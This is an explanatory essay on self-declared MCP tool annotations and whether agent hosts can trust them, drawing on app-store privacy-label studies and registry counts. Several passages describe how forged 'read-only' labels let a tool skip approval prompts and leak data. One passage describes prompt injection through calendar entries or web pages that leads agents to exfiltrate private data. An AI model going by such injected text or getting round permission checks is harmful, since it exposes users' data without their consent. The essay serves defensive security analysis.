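# Self-declared capability labels and the integrity of agent permission systems

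## What is a self-declared capability label, and how does a permission system use it?

A self-declared capability label is a short machine-readable statement by the builder of a software tool about what the tool can do or how risky it is. A typical label is "read-only". Such labels matter because of AI agents, which are language models running inside an application that lets them act as well as write. They act through tools, which are functions that do things like search a mailbox, edit a file or query a database. Most people want an agent to ask before it deletes their files, but not every time it looks something up. The application therefore needs to tell these cases apart before a tool runs. The builder is an obvious person to ask because they know the code, but they are also the person whose work the application is trying to check.

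The labels discussed most here belong to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that agent applications use to discover and call tools built by other people. The software developer Nuri (2025) recounts in *MCP Tool Annotations* that Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and that the revision dated 26 March 2025 added labels. In MCP, the labels are called "annotations" and "hints".

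### One tool call, from request to effect

Suppose a user keeps work notes on a laptop and installs a small program that can search them. In the vocabulary of Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), that program is a server: it offers tools over MCP. The application in which the user talks to the model is the host. The host runs the model, manages the connections to servers, enforces security policy and handles the user's consent. (Inside the host, a component named the client talks to each server. Many MCP documents use "client" loosely for the whole host, and for questions of permission the difference rarely matters.)

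The notes server offers one tool, `search_notes`. To find out what is on offer, the host sends a `tools/list` message, and the server returns a definition like this one:

```json
{
  "name": "search_notes",
  "description": "Search the user's notes and return matching passages",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["query"]
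  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": false }
}
```

The server's author wrote every line of the tool's definition, including the capability label on the last line. In that label, the author declares that the tool changes nothing and interacts with nothing outside a closed domain.

Now the user asks what the team decided about the Lisbon office. The host gives the model the question along with the tool's name, description and parameters, and the model produces a structured request to call `search_notes` with the query "Lisbon office". This request is text, and nothing happens until the host acts on it. The permission system operates at this point, where the host can run the call, refuse it, or show an approval prompt that holds the call until a person allows or denies it. If the call goes ahead, the host sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments,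 the server runs its own code, and the result comes back for the model to use in its answer.

The label thus reaches the host in the tool list, before any call, while the code it describes runs later, on the server. No message in the protocol shows that the code matches the label. The host has access to the arguments it sends and the result it receives. Unless it also controls the machine or network on which the server runs, it can't distinguish a search that only reads a file from one that also copies the query to a third party.

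Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that a human "should" always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications "should" show confirmation prompts and display the tool's inputs before sending them, to avoid leaking data by accident. These are recommendations, since "should" is weaker than "must" in technical standards, and MCP prescribes no particular user interface. Displaying the inputs also gives only limited protection. For `search_notes`, the user would see the words "Lisbon office" but not where the server sends them.

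### The four hints and their defaults

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) label can contain a display title and four true-or-false hints. The definitions below follow the protocol's Python types for its latest revision, dated 28 July 2026. The last column draws on the maintainers' account of how a host might respond.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the approval prompt if true |
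| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates; false means that it only adds things | true | Show a warning before the call if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry safely after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open world of external entities, as a web search does | true | Scrutinise the output for untrusted content if true |

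`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only to tools that aren't read-only. For example, Nuri maintains a server that lets agents manage Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines. Its `helm_list` tool, which lists installed packages, carries `readOnlyHint: true`. Its `helm_uninstall` tool carries `destructiveHint: true` because it removes a package, and `idempotentHint: true` because uninstalling the same package again has no further effect on the cluster.

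All of these fields are optional, and a host that follows the specification fills each gap with the pessimistic value, so an unlabelled tool counts as dangerous. If `search_notes` has no label, the host must treat it as a tool that may modify or destroy data, isn't safe to retry and reaches the outside world. The user then gets a prompt for every search, which is a nuisance, but omitting the label never makes the tool look safer than it is.

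This holds only where hosts apply the defaults, and some don't. Nuri found that VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, offers users a review of an open-world tool's output only when the builder has explicitly set `openWorldHint` to true, so leaving the hint unset avoids the review just as setting it to false would.

When a host follows the defaults, every value a builder can set that differs from the default lowers the tool's apparent risk, by marking it as read-only, non-destructive, repeatable or closed. Labels can therefore affect how the host treats a tool only by making it look safer than an unlabelled one.

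The labels are true-or-false fields, but their definitions are also loose enough that two careful builders could label the same tool differently. Nuri sets `openWorldHint: true` on `helm_list` because it contacts a cluster, but calls this a judgement call because what counts as external is unclear. Under OpenAI's guidance for plugin builders, a private workspace isn't open-world merely because someone hosts it elsewhere. Definitions of "read-only" also differ. The protocol's type definitions define it only as not modifying the tool's "environment", whereas the C# documentation in Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines it as creating, updating and deleting no data "in any system".

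The four hints cover much less than specialists have wanted to record about a tool. The US standards agency NIST gathered about 140 experts for a workshop on agent tools, and NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published in August 2025, lists seven ways to classify a tool, including by the severity and reversibility of possible harm, the tool's reliability, and how easily someone can monitor its effects. One of the resulting grids combines three levels of access (read-only, constrained-write and write) with trusted and untrusted environments, which is fairly close to what `readOnlyHint` and `openWorldHint` try to capture. The participants also recognised that any classification by risk depends on the conditions of deployment. A tool's builder usually doesn't know those conditions, so whoever labels `search_notes`, for example, can't tell whether the notes hold recipes or the terms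 of a merger.

### What use is a flag that nobody can trust?

Before the labels shipped, their designers saw that the main difficulty was trust. When Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), reviewed the proposal by Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, he agreed that the information would be very useful if one could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title, and especially those that describe what a tool does. The MCP maintainers recount this in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog.

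They compromised by making every field a "hint", which is not guaranteed to describe the tool faithfully. Hosts must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Beyond that, each host decides how much weight to give a hint based on what it knows about the server. Some of Hosmer's stricter position remains in the comments of the type definitions, according to which clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

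Under the compromise, each host has to decide whether to trust the server instead of whether to trust the label. This is easy for a company that runs both the servers and the application that calls them, and the labels can reasonably drive its policy. It is much harder for a server that somebody found on the internet. According to the maintainers, most hosts treat every installed server as equally trusted. But a user who installs a notes server wants to search notes and has probably not read the code. Even an honest builder may be careless or fail to update a label after the code changes.

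`destructiveHint: true` is credible from any builder, because a malicious one gains nothing by declaring a tool destructive. But it is also the default, so declaring it adds almost no information for a host that already assumes the worst. Reassuring declarations do change a host's behaviour, and a dishonest builder would forge those. Spahr-Summers's doubt was therefore sound. Calling the fields hints didn't resolve it, and the name only made clear to host developers that they had to handle the problem themselves.

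### Where the proposals for new labels stand

The vocabulary has not changed since. Nuri, who last updated the guide on 23 October 2026, counts three further revisions of the specification, all with the same five fields and defaults. The July 2026 revision rebuilt other parts of MCP, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists dozens of changes, none of them to the hints. The closest is a new requirement that tool lists include a freshness time, which suggests how long hosts may keep a copy before fetching the list again.

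The March 2026 post lists five open proposals to extend the set. Two were drafts: SEP-1913, on trust and sensitivity, and SEP-1984, a broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces (SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal). Three narrower ones, `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`, were at the earlier "proposal" stage. In April an interest group formed to consider such ideas together. Its leaders, Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, also wrote SEP-1913. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* put four drafts on the group's first agenda: SEP-1913, SEP-1984, a scheme for model preferences, and SEP-1862, on "tool resolution". The group can only make recommendations. By late October SEP-1913 was still a draft, and none of the proposals had been accepted.

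A tool that can either read or delete files, depending on an argument, needs a fixed label that covers its most dangerous mode, even when the agent only wants to read. SEP-1862 proposes that the host send the intended arguments to the server before the call and get back a label for that call alone. Nuri suggests splitting such a tool in two, which needs no change to the protocol.

SEP-1913 responds to a bigger problem, which the maintainers explain using what the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Language models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page or an email, so an agent with all three abilities may read something private and send it out on the attacker's behalf. Researchers have demonstrated this with a malicious calendar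 entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. Every tool in such a session could carry an accurate label, because the danger comes from the combination. Adding a web reader and an email tool to a session that has `search_notes` makes the session dangerous without changing `search_notes` itself.

In a November 2025 code change recorded on the discussion page of *SEP-1862*, Morrow summarizes the idea as putting markers on the results of tool calls as well as on the tools. The markers would flag sensitive data, private data or signs of malicious activity, and record where the data came from. Propagation rules would keep the sensitivity markers in force as the data moves through later calls. A host could then detect that the session holds private notes and apply stricter rules to sending email. Tools that web pages offer to agents in the browser already have a similar but more limited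 feature. The *WebMCPAnnotation interface* page in the documentation for Puppeteer, a browser-automation library, includes an `untrustedContent` hint for output that may contain material from users or third parties.

These additions would let a host reason about combinations, which the four current hints barely allow. They wouldn't settle whether the host can trust the server, because a server that misdescribes its tools can also misdescribe its results, and preflight answers come from the server too. The maintainers' tests for new proposals reflect some of this caution. One test is whether a hint is useful without trust. Another came from the maintainer Jonathan Hefner, who objected that an early draft didn't make clear how a client would behave differently on receiving the new annotations.

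### Information, permission and enforcement

A declaration can inform the user, serve as input to a permission decision, or set a limit that the system enforces. Much confusion about labels comes from treating these roles as one. A false declaration does different damage in each role, as a change to `search_notes` shows.

Suppose the builder releases a second version of `search_notes` that also sends each query to an outside service, but leaves the label unchanged. The builder may mean no harm, and perhaps only wants to find related terms and improve the results. When the user next asks about the Lisbon office, the query leaves the laptop. `openWorldHint: false` is now a false-safe label, meaning one that declares a tool less dangerous than it is. It is less clear whether `readOnlyHint: true` is also false, because that hint was made to warn of changes to data, and a tool can leak data without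 changing any. A builder could defend it on the wording of the type definitions, since the tool still modifies nothing in the user's notes. On the C# wording, it is false if the outside service stores the query, as many services would.

A client could use the label to inform the user, showing it next to the tool's name in a settings page or an approval prompt. The person who reads "read-only, closed domain" before approving version 2 is misled, but still makes the decision and may have other reasons to be suspicious. This use was nearly absent in March 2026, when the maintainers wrote that they knew of no MCP client that showed annotations as context in approval prompts.

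When a host uses the same label to make a permission decision, the user doesn't see it happen. The host reads `readOnlyHint: true`, skips the prompt and runs the call. If the label is false, the query goes out unseen, and the user has lost the only chance to question it. Hosts can reduce this risk by combining the label with other evidence. For example, the maintainers describe a rule that blocks open-world tools in any session that has already accessed private data. But that rule would let version 2 through, because it is still labeled as closed-domain.

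With an enforced limit, by contrast, the system restricts the program to what its builder declared. Nuri's Kubernetes server does this only partly. With `read_only = true` in its configuration, it exposes only the tools labeled `readOnlyHint: true`, and an agent can't call the others. In Nuri's test, this cut the list from 23 tools to 15. The filter still relies on the labels, so the server would expose a tool that is labeled read-only but can write. Nuri also warns that the mode isn't a sandbox, because one of the read-only tools returns the cluster's credentials, and an agent that can also run shell commands could use them to make changes.

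To fully enforce the "closed domain" label on `search_notes`, the system would run the server without network access. Version 2 would then fail when it tried to contact the outside service. The notes would stay on the laptop whether the builder had lied, forgotten the label or never understood it, and the builder would have to ask openly for a wider permission to get the new feature working. MCP's hints, by design, don't impose such restrictions. The maintainers call an enforced declaration a contract and assign it to other layers of the system. They say anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should get it from network controls or a sandbox.

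## Why would a tool's builder label it wrongly?

Suppose the developer of the notes server adds a second tool, `merge_notes`, which combines two notes into one and moves the originals to a trash folder. Its label includes `destructiveHint: false`, so a host that relies on the label runs the merge without a warning. A week later, a user looks for one of the originals and can't find it. The label could have come about in at least four ways, which need different remedies.

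The builder may have lied, which nothing in the protocol prevents.

The builder may simply have been careless. Perhaps they copied the label from another tool in the same file, such as `search_notes`, and changed only the name. Or perhaps they described their own code correctly but never checked what a library it calls does.

The builder and the user may also disagree about what "destructive" means. Model Context Protocol's maintainers contrast destructive changes with additive ones, and on that reading `merge_notes` is destructive because it removes two notes from where the user left them. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the same hint as marking irreversible actions, and on that reading `merge_notes` is not destructive because the user can restore the notes from the trash. The readings also conflict over sending an email, which only adds a message but can't be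 undone. A builder who learned one reading will, in good faith, mislabel some tools by the standard of the other.

Finally, there may be no correct label to give, so the builder may not have made a mistake. If `merge_notes` has an option to keep the originals, no single label fits every call. How dangerous the tool is also depends on the other tools in the session.

The host receives the same value, `false`, in all four cases, but the causes need different remedies. Punishment mainly deters builders who lie, while a clearer definition of "destructive" can only help those who mislabel a tool by mistake. The choice of remedy therefore depends on which causes are common, and builders' incentives give a first idea of that.

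### Who gains from a safe label, and who pays for it

Builders benefit from a safe label that spares the user an approval prompt, because a tool that runs without interruptions is more pleasant to use and can work while the user is away. The maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction. If two notes servers do the same job and only one triggers a prompt at every merge, many users will prefer the other, and may never learn that the one with the prompts was labeled accurately.

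A false label harms the tool's users more than its builder. If `merge_notes` loses a user's contract, the builder loses at most some reputation, and only if the user works out which tool was responsible. The protocol doesn't fine builders or make them compensate anyone. Builders therefore have a reason to label doubtful cases "safe", and little reason to spend an afternoon checking. Even a well-meaning builder who gets ten complaints about prompts and none about lost notes will naturally start to think of the tool as harmless.

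This argument has two limits. First, *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of destructive tool calls that assumes honest servers, points out that an annotation protects a user only if the host prompts because of it. By the same logic, a false annotation benefits a builder only if the host skips a prompt because of it. Second, many builders don't use annotations to avoid prompts even when they could do so honestly. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools, and builders who were thinking hard about prompts would be unlikely to leave the fields blank.

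### How much should a host believe a safe label?

Three quantities determine how often a safe label is false. Let *d* be the share of all tools that are destructive, *f* the share of destructive tools that carry a safe label, and *h* the share of harmless tools that carry one. The probability that a tool with a safe label is in fact destructive is then

P = df / (df + (1 − d)h)

With the illustrative values d = 0.2, f = 0.1 and h = 0.5, 200 of every 1,000 tools are destructive, and 20 of those carry a safe label. So do 400 of the 800 harmless tools. That makes 20 of the 420 safe labels false, so P is about 4.8%. Without a label, the host's best estimate of the chance that a tool is destructive would have been 20%, so the label is quite informative.

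The result is quite sensitive to the behaviour of honest builders:

| Situation | d | f | h | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| Destructive tools get safe labels three times as often | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.0% |
| Few harmless tools have labels | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20.0% |
| Hardly any harmless tools have labels | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 33.3% |
| Every tool gets a safe label | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 20.0% |

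In the third row, builders lie no more than before, but the label is worthless because harmless tools no longer carry it more often than destructive ones. In the fourth row, harmless tools carry it less often than destructive ones, so a host would do better to be suspicious of it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derived from Bayes' rule the general condition that a mark of safety is evidence of safety only if safe things receive it more often than unsafe ones, which here means h > f. Missing labels on harmless tools therefore do some harm, even though the protocol treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous, because they make the existing labels less believable.

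*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found that only 3.1% of 98,291 tools declare a destructive operation. Nobody knows how many actually perform one, so the figure could be low because few tools are destructive or because few builders label them honestly.

Even a well-measured *P* isn't enough to decide whether to prompt. Let *c* be the burden of one prompt and *L* the average damage a prompt would prevent per call to a falsely labelled tool. Skipping the prompt is worthwhile when *P* × *L* is less than *c*. At *P* = 4.8%, *L* must be below about 21 times *c*.

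Some invented figures show how this works. Say a prompt costs the user ten seconds. Say also that one call in a thousand to a falsely labelled tool destroys something, that the user would have refused that call if asked, and that repairing the damage takes an eight-hour day. Then L is about 29 seconds and P × L about 1.4 seconds, so the host should skip the prompt. Now let the tool work on a company's customer database, where the repair takes 1,000 hours of staff time. L becomes an hour, P × L is almost three minutes, and the host should ask every time. The label and its error rate are the same in both cases. What changed is the value of the data, which the label doesn't record. (A user who clicks "allow" without reading still pays the ten seconds and prevents nothing, which lowers L and weakens the case for prompting.)

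### Why the average doesn't cover a liar

This calculation treats the tool as a random draw from a population. That is reasonable if wrong labels come from carelessness, since a careless builder is about as likely to mislabel a trivial tool as an important one, but not if the builder chooses to lie.

If someone adds a malicious tool to the thousand and labels it safe though it is destructive, 21 of 421 safe labels are false, and P rises from 4.8% to 5.0%. Few surveys would detect that change, but for a user who installs the tool, the probability that its label is false is 100%.

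The formula multiplies an average error rate by an average loss, but an attacker will try to get the tool installed where the loss is largest, such as at a company with a customer database. *f* can also change in response to the host's policy. Once popular hosts skip prompts for tools marked read-only, attackers have more reason to forge that label, so an error rate measured before the policy may not hold after it. A host could try to estimate *f* separately for each builder, but an attacker can publish under a new name with no record.

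So a low average error rate is a decent argument for relaxing permission prompts for tools from builders the host already has reason to think honest, but it doesn't protect the host against other builders.

### What happened with privacy labels in the app stores?

Agent tools have had labels only since 2025, but phone apps have had a similar system for longer. Since December 2020 Apple has required developers to declare on the App Store which data their apps collect and why, and Google followed in 2022 with the Data Safety section of Google Play. In both cases developers describe their own apps, and their answers help users decide whether to install them. Researchers can then run the apps and compare what they do with what the developers declared.

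In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) compared the privacy labels of iPhone apps with the apps' behaviour. They collected 366,685 apps and picked out those that call sensitive system functions or whose label conflicts with their privacy policy. They ran a sample of these on jailbroken iPhones for three minutes each and compared the values that the system functions returned with the traffic leaving the phone. Of the 5,102 apps that ran to the end, 3,423 (67%) had a label that didn't match their behaviour. Of these, 3,281 sent data that the label omitted, and 1,628 gave a wrong purpose for data they sent.

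The 67% is not an estimate for the whole App Store, since the sample came from apps that already looked relevant or suspicious. On the other hand, the automated system found only 61% of the violations that students found when they explored a set of apps by hand, though 89% of its alarms were correct.

*Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) tested almost 5,000 popular free Google Play apps in several rounds up to September 2023, running each for five minutes, and found at least one discrepancy in 81%. Google's form covers data that leaves the device, but the researchers counted data as "collected" when the app called the function that returns it, whether or not the app then sent it. For sharing with third parties, they monitored network traffic, and the figure was about 43%. They also counted flows that Google exempts from disclosure, such as data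 that a server processes only "ephemerally". Some of the 81% may therefore have followed Google's rules and still left their users uninformed.

*AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem persists in apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. It tested 324 apps for 20 minutes each. Of the 247 that sent any traffic, 188 violated at least one of their disclosures, which included privacy labels, privacy policies and a separate file for Apple's reviewers. Labels had the most violations, 1,785, and in 658 of these the developer had declared on the label that the app did not collect data it was sending. Apple reproduced the findings.

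### Lies, slips or confusion?

High error rates by themselves don't support the incentive argument, because confused developers would produce them too. The errors that researchers have traced seem to come mostly from confusion and carelessness, much of it about other people's code. Apps contain many software development kits (SDKs), ready-made components for tasks like advertising or crash reporting, and developers must also declare what data these collect. Arkalakis and colleagues traced 59% of the discrepancies to such third-party code and 41% to the app's own.

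Even a conscientious developer can mislabel a tool by following poor guidance. Xiao and colleagues checked 18 guides in which SDK makers tell developers what to declare, and found 14 of them incomplete, incorrect or vague. The analytics company Flurry collected precise locations through 76 apps, but its guide didn't mention location.

Developers describe the same difficulty in *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure* (Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig, 2026), which surveyed 41 Android developers and analysed 172 online discussions about Google's form. The developers were fairly confident that they knew which data their apps collect, but much less confident about translating this into Google's categories. Of those surveyed, 36.6% did no categorising at all, which the researchers think could mean ticking everything, ticking nothing or guessing. One said that their app was simple, so there was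 "no need to care about this".

Some of the errors come from real disagreements. Xiong and colleagues wrote to 119 developers and received ten replies. Four disputed the findings or how the data was classified, and one of them argued that a token for measuring advertisements isn't a device identifier. Five thought their labels already covered what the researchers had observed.

There is also evidence of dishonesty, though less of it. Xiao and colleagues found 169 apps that sent private data out through the phone's browser, which Apple's disclosure rule arguably doesn't cover. They also found 15 apps built with Appy Pie, a service that generates apps for small businesses, that were labeled as collecting no data even though their own privacy policies or descriptions contradicted this. One of them sent its users' precise locations to Appy Pie's servers. Another 347 developers claimed that data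 was needed for the app to work when it was actually used for advertising. Some of this could be sloppiness, though it worked in the developers' favor.

Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Because I didn't touch these and even don't know why I should*, come closest to testing motive. They emailed 7,000 developers of iPhone apps, received 128 replies and interviewed 19 people. They concluded that inaccurate or late labels result less from intent than from uncertainty, divided responsibility and poor tools. But developers also described incentives. Some use the label to market their apps as privacy-friendly, and one said that Apple approves releases much faster when an app collects no data. A developer could get either benefit with a false label. Most interviewees had no procedure for checking their labels, and one took Apple's approval as confirmation that the label was fine, although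 Apple, according to Xiao and colleagues, states that it hasn't verified the information.

Interviews are a poor way to detect lies, because a developer who falsified a label is unlikely to answer a university's email about it. Fewer than 2% of the developers contacted replied.

The incentive argument also predicts that errors should make apps look better than they are. The large studies appear to confirm this, but their method can detect only data flows that the label omits. It can't detect excessive declarations, because an app that doesn't send a declared type of data during a five-minute run might still send it later. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) checked 70 Google forms for both kinds of error and found that 11% declared too much and 13% too little. Its test was crude, since it counted as under-reporting any form that declared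 at most one type of data, including that of the privacy-minded messenger Signal. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that developers' errors all make their apps look better.

Other recent work, including *PrivPRISM* (2026) and *Disclosure Divergence* (2026), compares Google's declarations with the apps' privacy policies. This takes less work and scales well, but the developer writes both documents, so a match may only mean that the developer made the same mistake in both.

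### Trust seals and adverse selection

Edelman's study of websites concerns a different danger. A mark of safety can attract the wrong applicants, a problem economists call adverse selection. In the 2000s many sites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices for a fee and relied largely on the sites' own assessments. A site with a good reputation gains little from a seal and a dubious one gains a lot, so dubious sites have more reason to want a seal that is easy to get.

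Edelman tested the idea on roughly half a million of the most visited sites, using data from a firm called SiteAdvisor. Its automated systems gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed downloads on virtual machines to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. In the notation used above, *f* was 0.38% and *h* was 0.17%, so the seal was evidence against a site's trustworthiness. The gap narrowed but remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail such tests.

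The membership also got worse over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its full list of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had only current data on behaviour, and assumed that sites hadn't changed. One explanation is that users learn slowly, so respectable early members build a reputation that later, worse members can exploit.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants fail to earn certification and that every successful applicant has to change something first. It could also have pointed out that Edelman tested for things the seal never promised, since TRUSTe's privacy programme didn't restrict spyware downloads or the volume of email. That would have fairly defended TRUSTe's honesty but not the seal's usefulness, because users took the seal as a general sign of a decent business, much as a user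 might take "read-only" to mean that a tool can't leak their notes. Another reason for caution about the study is that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which the paper discloses.

BBBOnLine, a rival seal programme, examined applicants more thoroughly, and only 3 of its 287 sites (1.0%) were untrustworthy. Edelman reads this as a sign that stricter checks help, which may well be true, but the difference from uncertified sites wasn't statistically significant. The programme was slow and small, and later closed to new applicants.

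### Where the comparison with agent tools breaks down

The app-store percentages shouldn't be applied to MCP. Apple's form has 32 kinds of data and six purposes, and one wrong entry is enough to count an app as mislabeled, whereas an MCP label has four true-or-false hints. Much of the mislabeling in apps also comes from embedded advertising and analytics, which matter less for a tool that merges notes, although the builder of a server that passes requests on to someone else's online service similarly can't see everything that service does.

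Carelessness should produce fewer false-safe labels in MCP than in the app stores. App developers must submit a privacy form to publish, and a careless developer may find "no data collected" the easiest answer. A careless tool builder leaves the hints out, and a host that follows the MCP specification then assumes the tool may be destructive. Carelessness can still produce false-safe labels in MCP when builders copy labels from one tool to the next or let a code generator fill them in. If it is a less common cause in MCP, a larger share of the false-safe labels there may be deliberate.

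Other differences make lying more attractive in MCP. Google rejects some apps when it detects undeclared data leaving the phone, and developers worry about this a great deal, but a builder can distribute an MCP server without going through any store. Getting a trust seal meant applying and paying for it, whereas adding `readOnlyHint: true` takes one line. A false privacy label also has to persuade a person, and many developers think people never read the labels. A program can act on a false tool label automatically and delete a file within seconds.

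## How often are labels missing, uninformative or wrong?

The app stores' error rates don't apply to agent tools, so researchers have to study the tools themselves, as several groups did in 2026. Missing labels are easy to count because a program can request a server's tool list and check for empty fields. Finding false labels is much harder because the researcher also has to establish what the code does. So far, researchers have done this check mostly for tools' prose descriptions and hardly at all for the hints.

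### How many tools have no label?

Builders can announce their servers in MCP's official registry, which listed 24,135 of them on 22 August 2026. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Haseeb Mohammed Afsar randomly selected 400 of the 7,258 active servers that users can install from npm, a large library of JavaScript packages, and run on their own computers. A test program launched each server once, without passwords or repairs, and requested a list of its tools.

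Of the 400 servers, 195 responded, 150 did not start, 53 required credentials, and two had packages that were no longer available. The servers that responded offered 2,766 tools, and 1,626 of those (the 58.8% mentioned earlier) had no hints.

Builders seem to decide once for a whole server whether to label its tools. Of the 195 servers, one offered no tools, 72 had labels on every tool and 122 had labels on none. Partly labelled servers must be rare, but they may still exist. Finding none among the 194 servers with tools only puts their share below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, and an earlier run of Afsar's found four among 214.

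This makes the 58.8% less certain than it looks. If each server's tools are either all labelled or all unlabelled, the study observed 194 independent decisions rather than 2,766. Counted by server, 63% of servers have no labels, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Counted by tool, the result depends heavily on a few big servers. The largest offered 300 tools, 11% of the total, and excluding it would change the rate to 54% if its tools were unlabelled, or to 66% if they were labelled.

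Afsar also ran the test program on 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers. Sixteen of them started, and 41.5% of their tools had no hints. Afsar's explanation is that hand-picked samples include many reference servers, which usually have labels because they exist partly to show other builders how things are done.

Popularity alone doesn't seem to make labels more common, though. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, ranked MCP projects on the code-sharing site GitHub by stars, screened them by hand and kept 100. Only 325 of the 1,856 tools on these servers (17.5%) had annotations. Age may partly explain this, because the team searched for the servers' known vulnerabilities in February 2026, half a year before Afsar's draw, and some of the most popular servers may be older than the labels.

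The same 1,856 tools all had a name, a description field and an input schema, the part of the definition that lists a tool's parameters. Afsar checked the schemas of the 2,766 tools and found no serious errors. So builders can get metadata right. They probably leave out hints because a tool works fine without them, whereas a broken schema stops it from working.

Some builders leave the hints out even when they have a reason to add them. Anthropic runs a directory of servers it has reviewed, and in a list of common reasons for delay or rejection, Anthropic puts missing annotations first, at 30% of rejections. OpenAI also calls incorrect or missing labels a common cause of rejection for plugins, without giving a figure. (Neither statement reveals what share of all submissions had the problem.)

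Rules like these reduce the number of missing labels, but they also require careless builders to enter something, just as app stores' privacy forms do for developers. Anthropic's review criteria call for `readOnlyHint: true` on read-only tools and `destructiveHint: true` on tools that modify or delete data. Anthropic scans every submission automatically, but its reviewers run a functional test of each tool only for the listings it selects for closer review. A high rate of labelling in a directory is therefore weak evidence that the labels are accurate.

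### Why do the counts disagree?

Afsar's sample contains only servers that run on the user's computer. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Artem Trofimov and Boris Novikov studied remote servers, which run on somebody else's machines and which the host reaches over the internet. They queried all 9,234 remote servers in the registry on 27 July 2026, and 4,838 of them returned a total of 98,291 tools. Of these tools, 26.0% had no hints, less than half the rate in Afsar's sample.

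One publisher, pipeworx-io, accounts for much of the gap. It runs 1,274 of the servers that responded. These servers offer 44,227 tools, 45% of the total, all of which have all four hints. Of the other publishers' tools, 52.8% have at least one hint.

| Study | Servers | Tools | No hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi, Fu and colleagues | 100 popular GitHub projects | 1,856 | 82.5% |
| Afsar, random draw | 195 local servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
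| Trofimov and Novikov, without pipeworx-io | 3,564 remote servers | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar, hand-picked set | 16 reference and popular servers | about 200 | 41.5% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, all | 4,838 remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |

With pipeworx-io excluded, Afsar's rate is 12 points above the census rate. That gap could be chance, since Afsar's result would move by about as much if the developers of the 300-tool server had made the opposite choice about labels. There may also be a real difference. A company that connects its product to AI applications through a remote server has more reason to satisfy a directory's reviewers than someone who publishes a small npm package in their spare time, though nobody has tested this explanation. The two snapshots are less than a month apart, so the passage of time can't explain much.

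Both studies also miss many servers, because about half of the local ones didn't start and nearly half of the remote ones didn't respond. The builders of those servers may also have been less careful with labels. A fair working figure for an ordinary server from the registry is that about half of its tools have no hints. This doesn't estimate how often users encounter such tools, because none of these counts is weighted by usage.

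### What does a filled-in label add?

An accurate label can still give the host little new information. The most common combination in the remote census is read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, which appears on 39.9% of the tools. Only the read-only value changes what the host would have assumed, because non-destructive and idempotent don't apply to a read-only tool and open-world is the default.

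The combination comes mostly from pipeworx-io's template. Without that publisher, the combination's share drops to 7.3%, which implies that about four-fifths of the publisher's tools carry it. The template may well be right, for example if those tools mostly look things up. But a host can't know whether someone thought about each tool or a script applied the same values to thousands of them. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the presence of a field is weak evidence that anyone chose it.

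Of the servers with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% use more than one combination of hints, so their builders, or the builders' code generators, distinguish between tools. But the distinctions are coarse. On the median server that uses hints, a single combination covers 79.4% of the tools.

`destructiveHint`, the field that bears most directly on harm, is present on 65.8% of the tools in the census, but only 12.9% of all tools have a meaningful value for it. Most of the tools that include the field are also marked read-only, so it doesn't apply to them. The 12.9% consists of 3.1% that declare a destructive operation and 9.8%, roughly 9,600 tools, that can change something but declare that they aren't destructive. Excluding pipeworx-io makes little difference to these figures, lowering the 12.9% to 11.7% and raising the 3.1% to 3.2%.

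The 3.1% merely repeat the default. Only the 9,600 reassuring declarations could remove a warning. In their census, Trofimov and Novikov didn't test whether these declarations are true, and they didn't call any of the tools or read any of their code.

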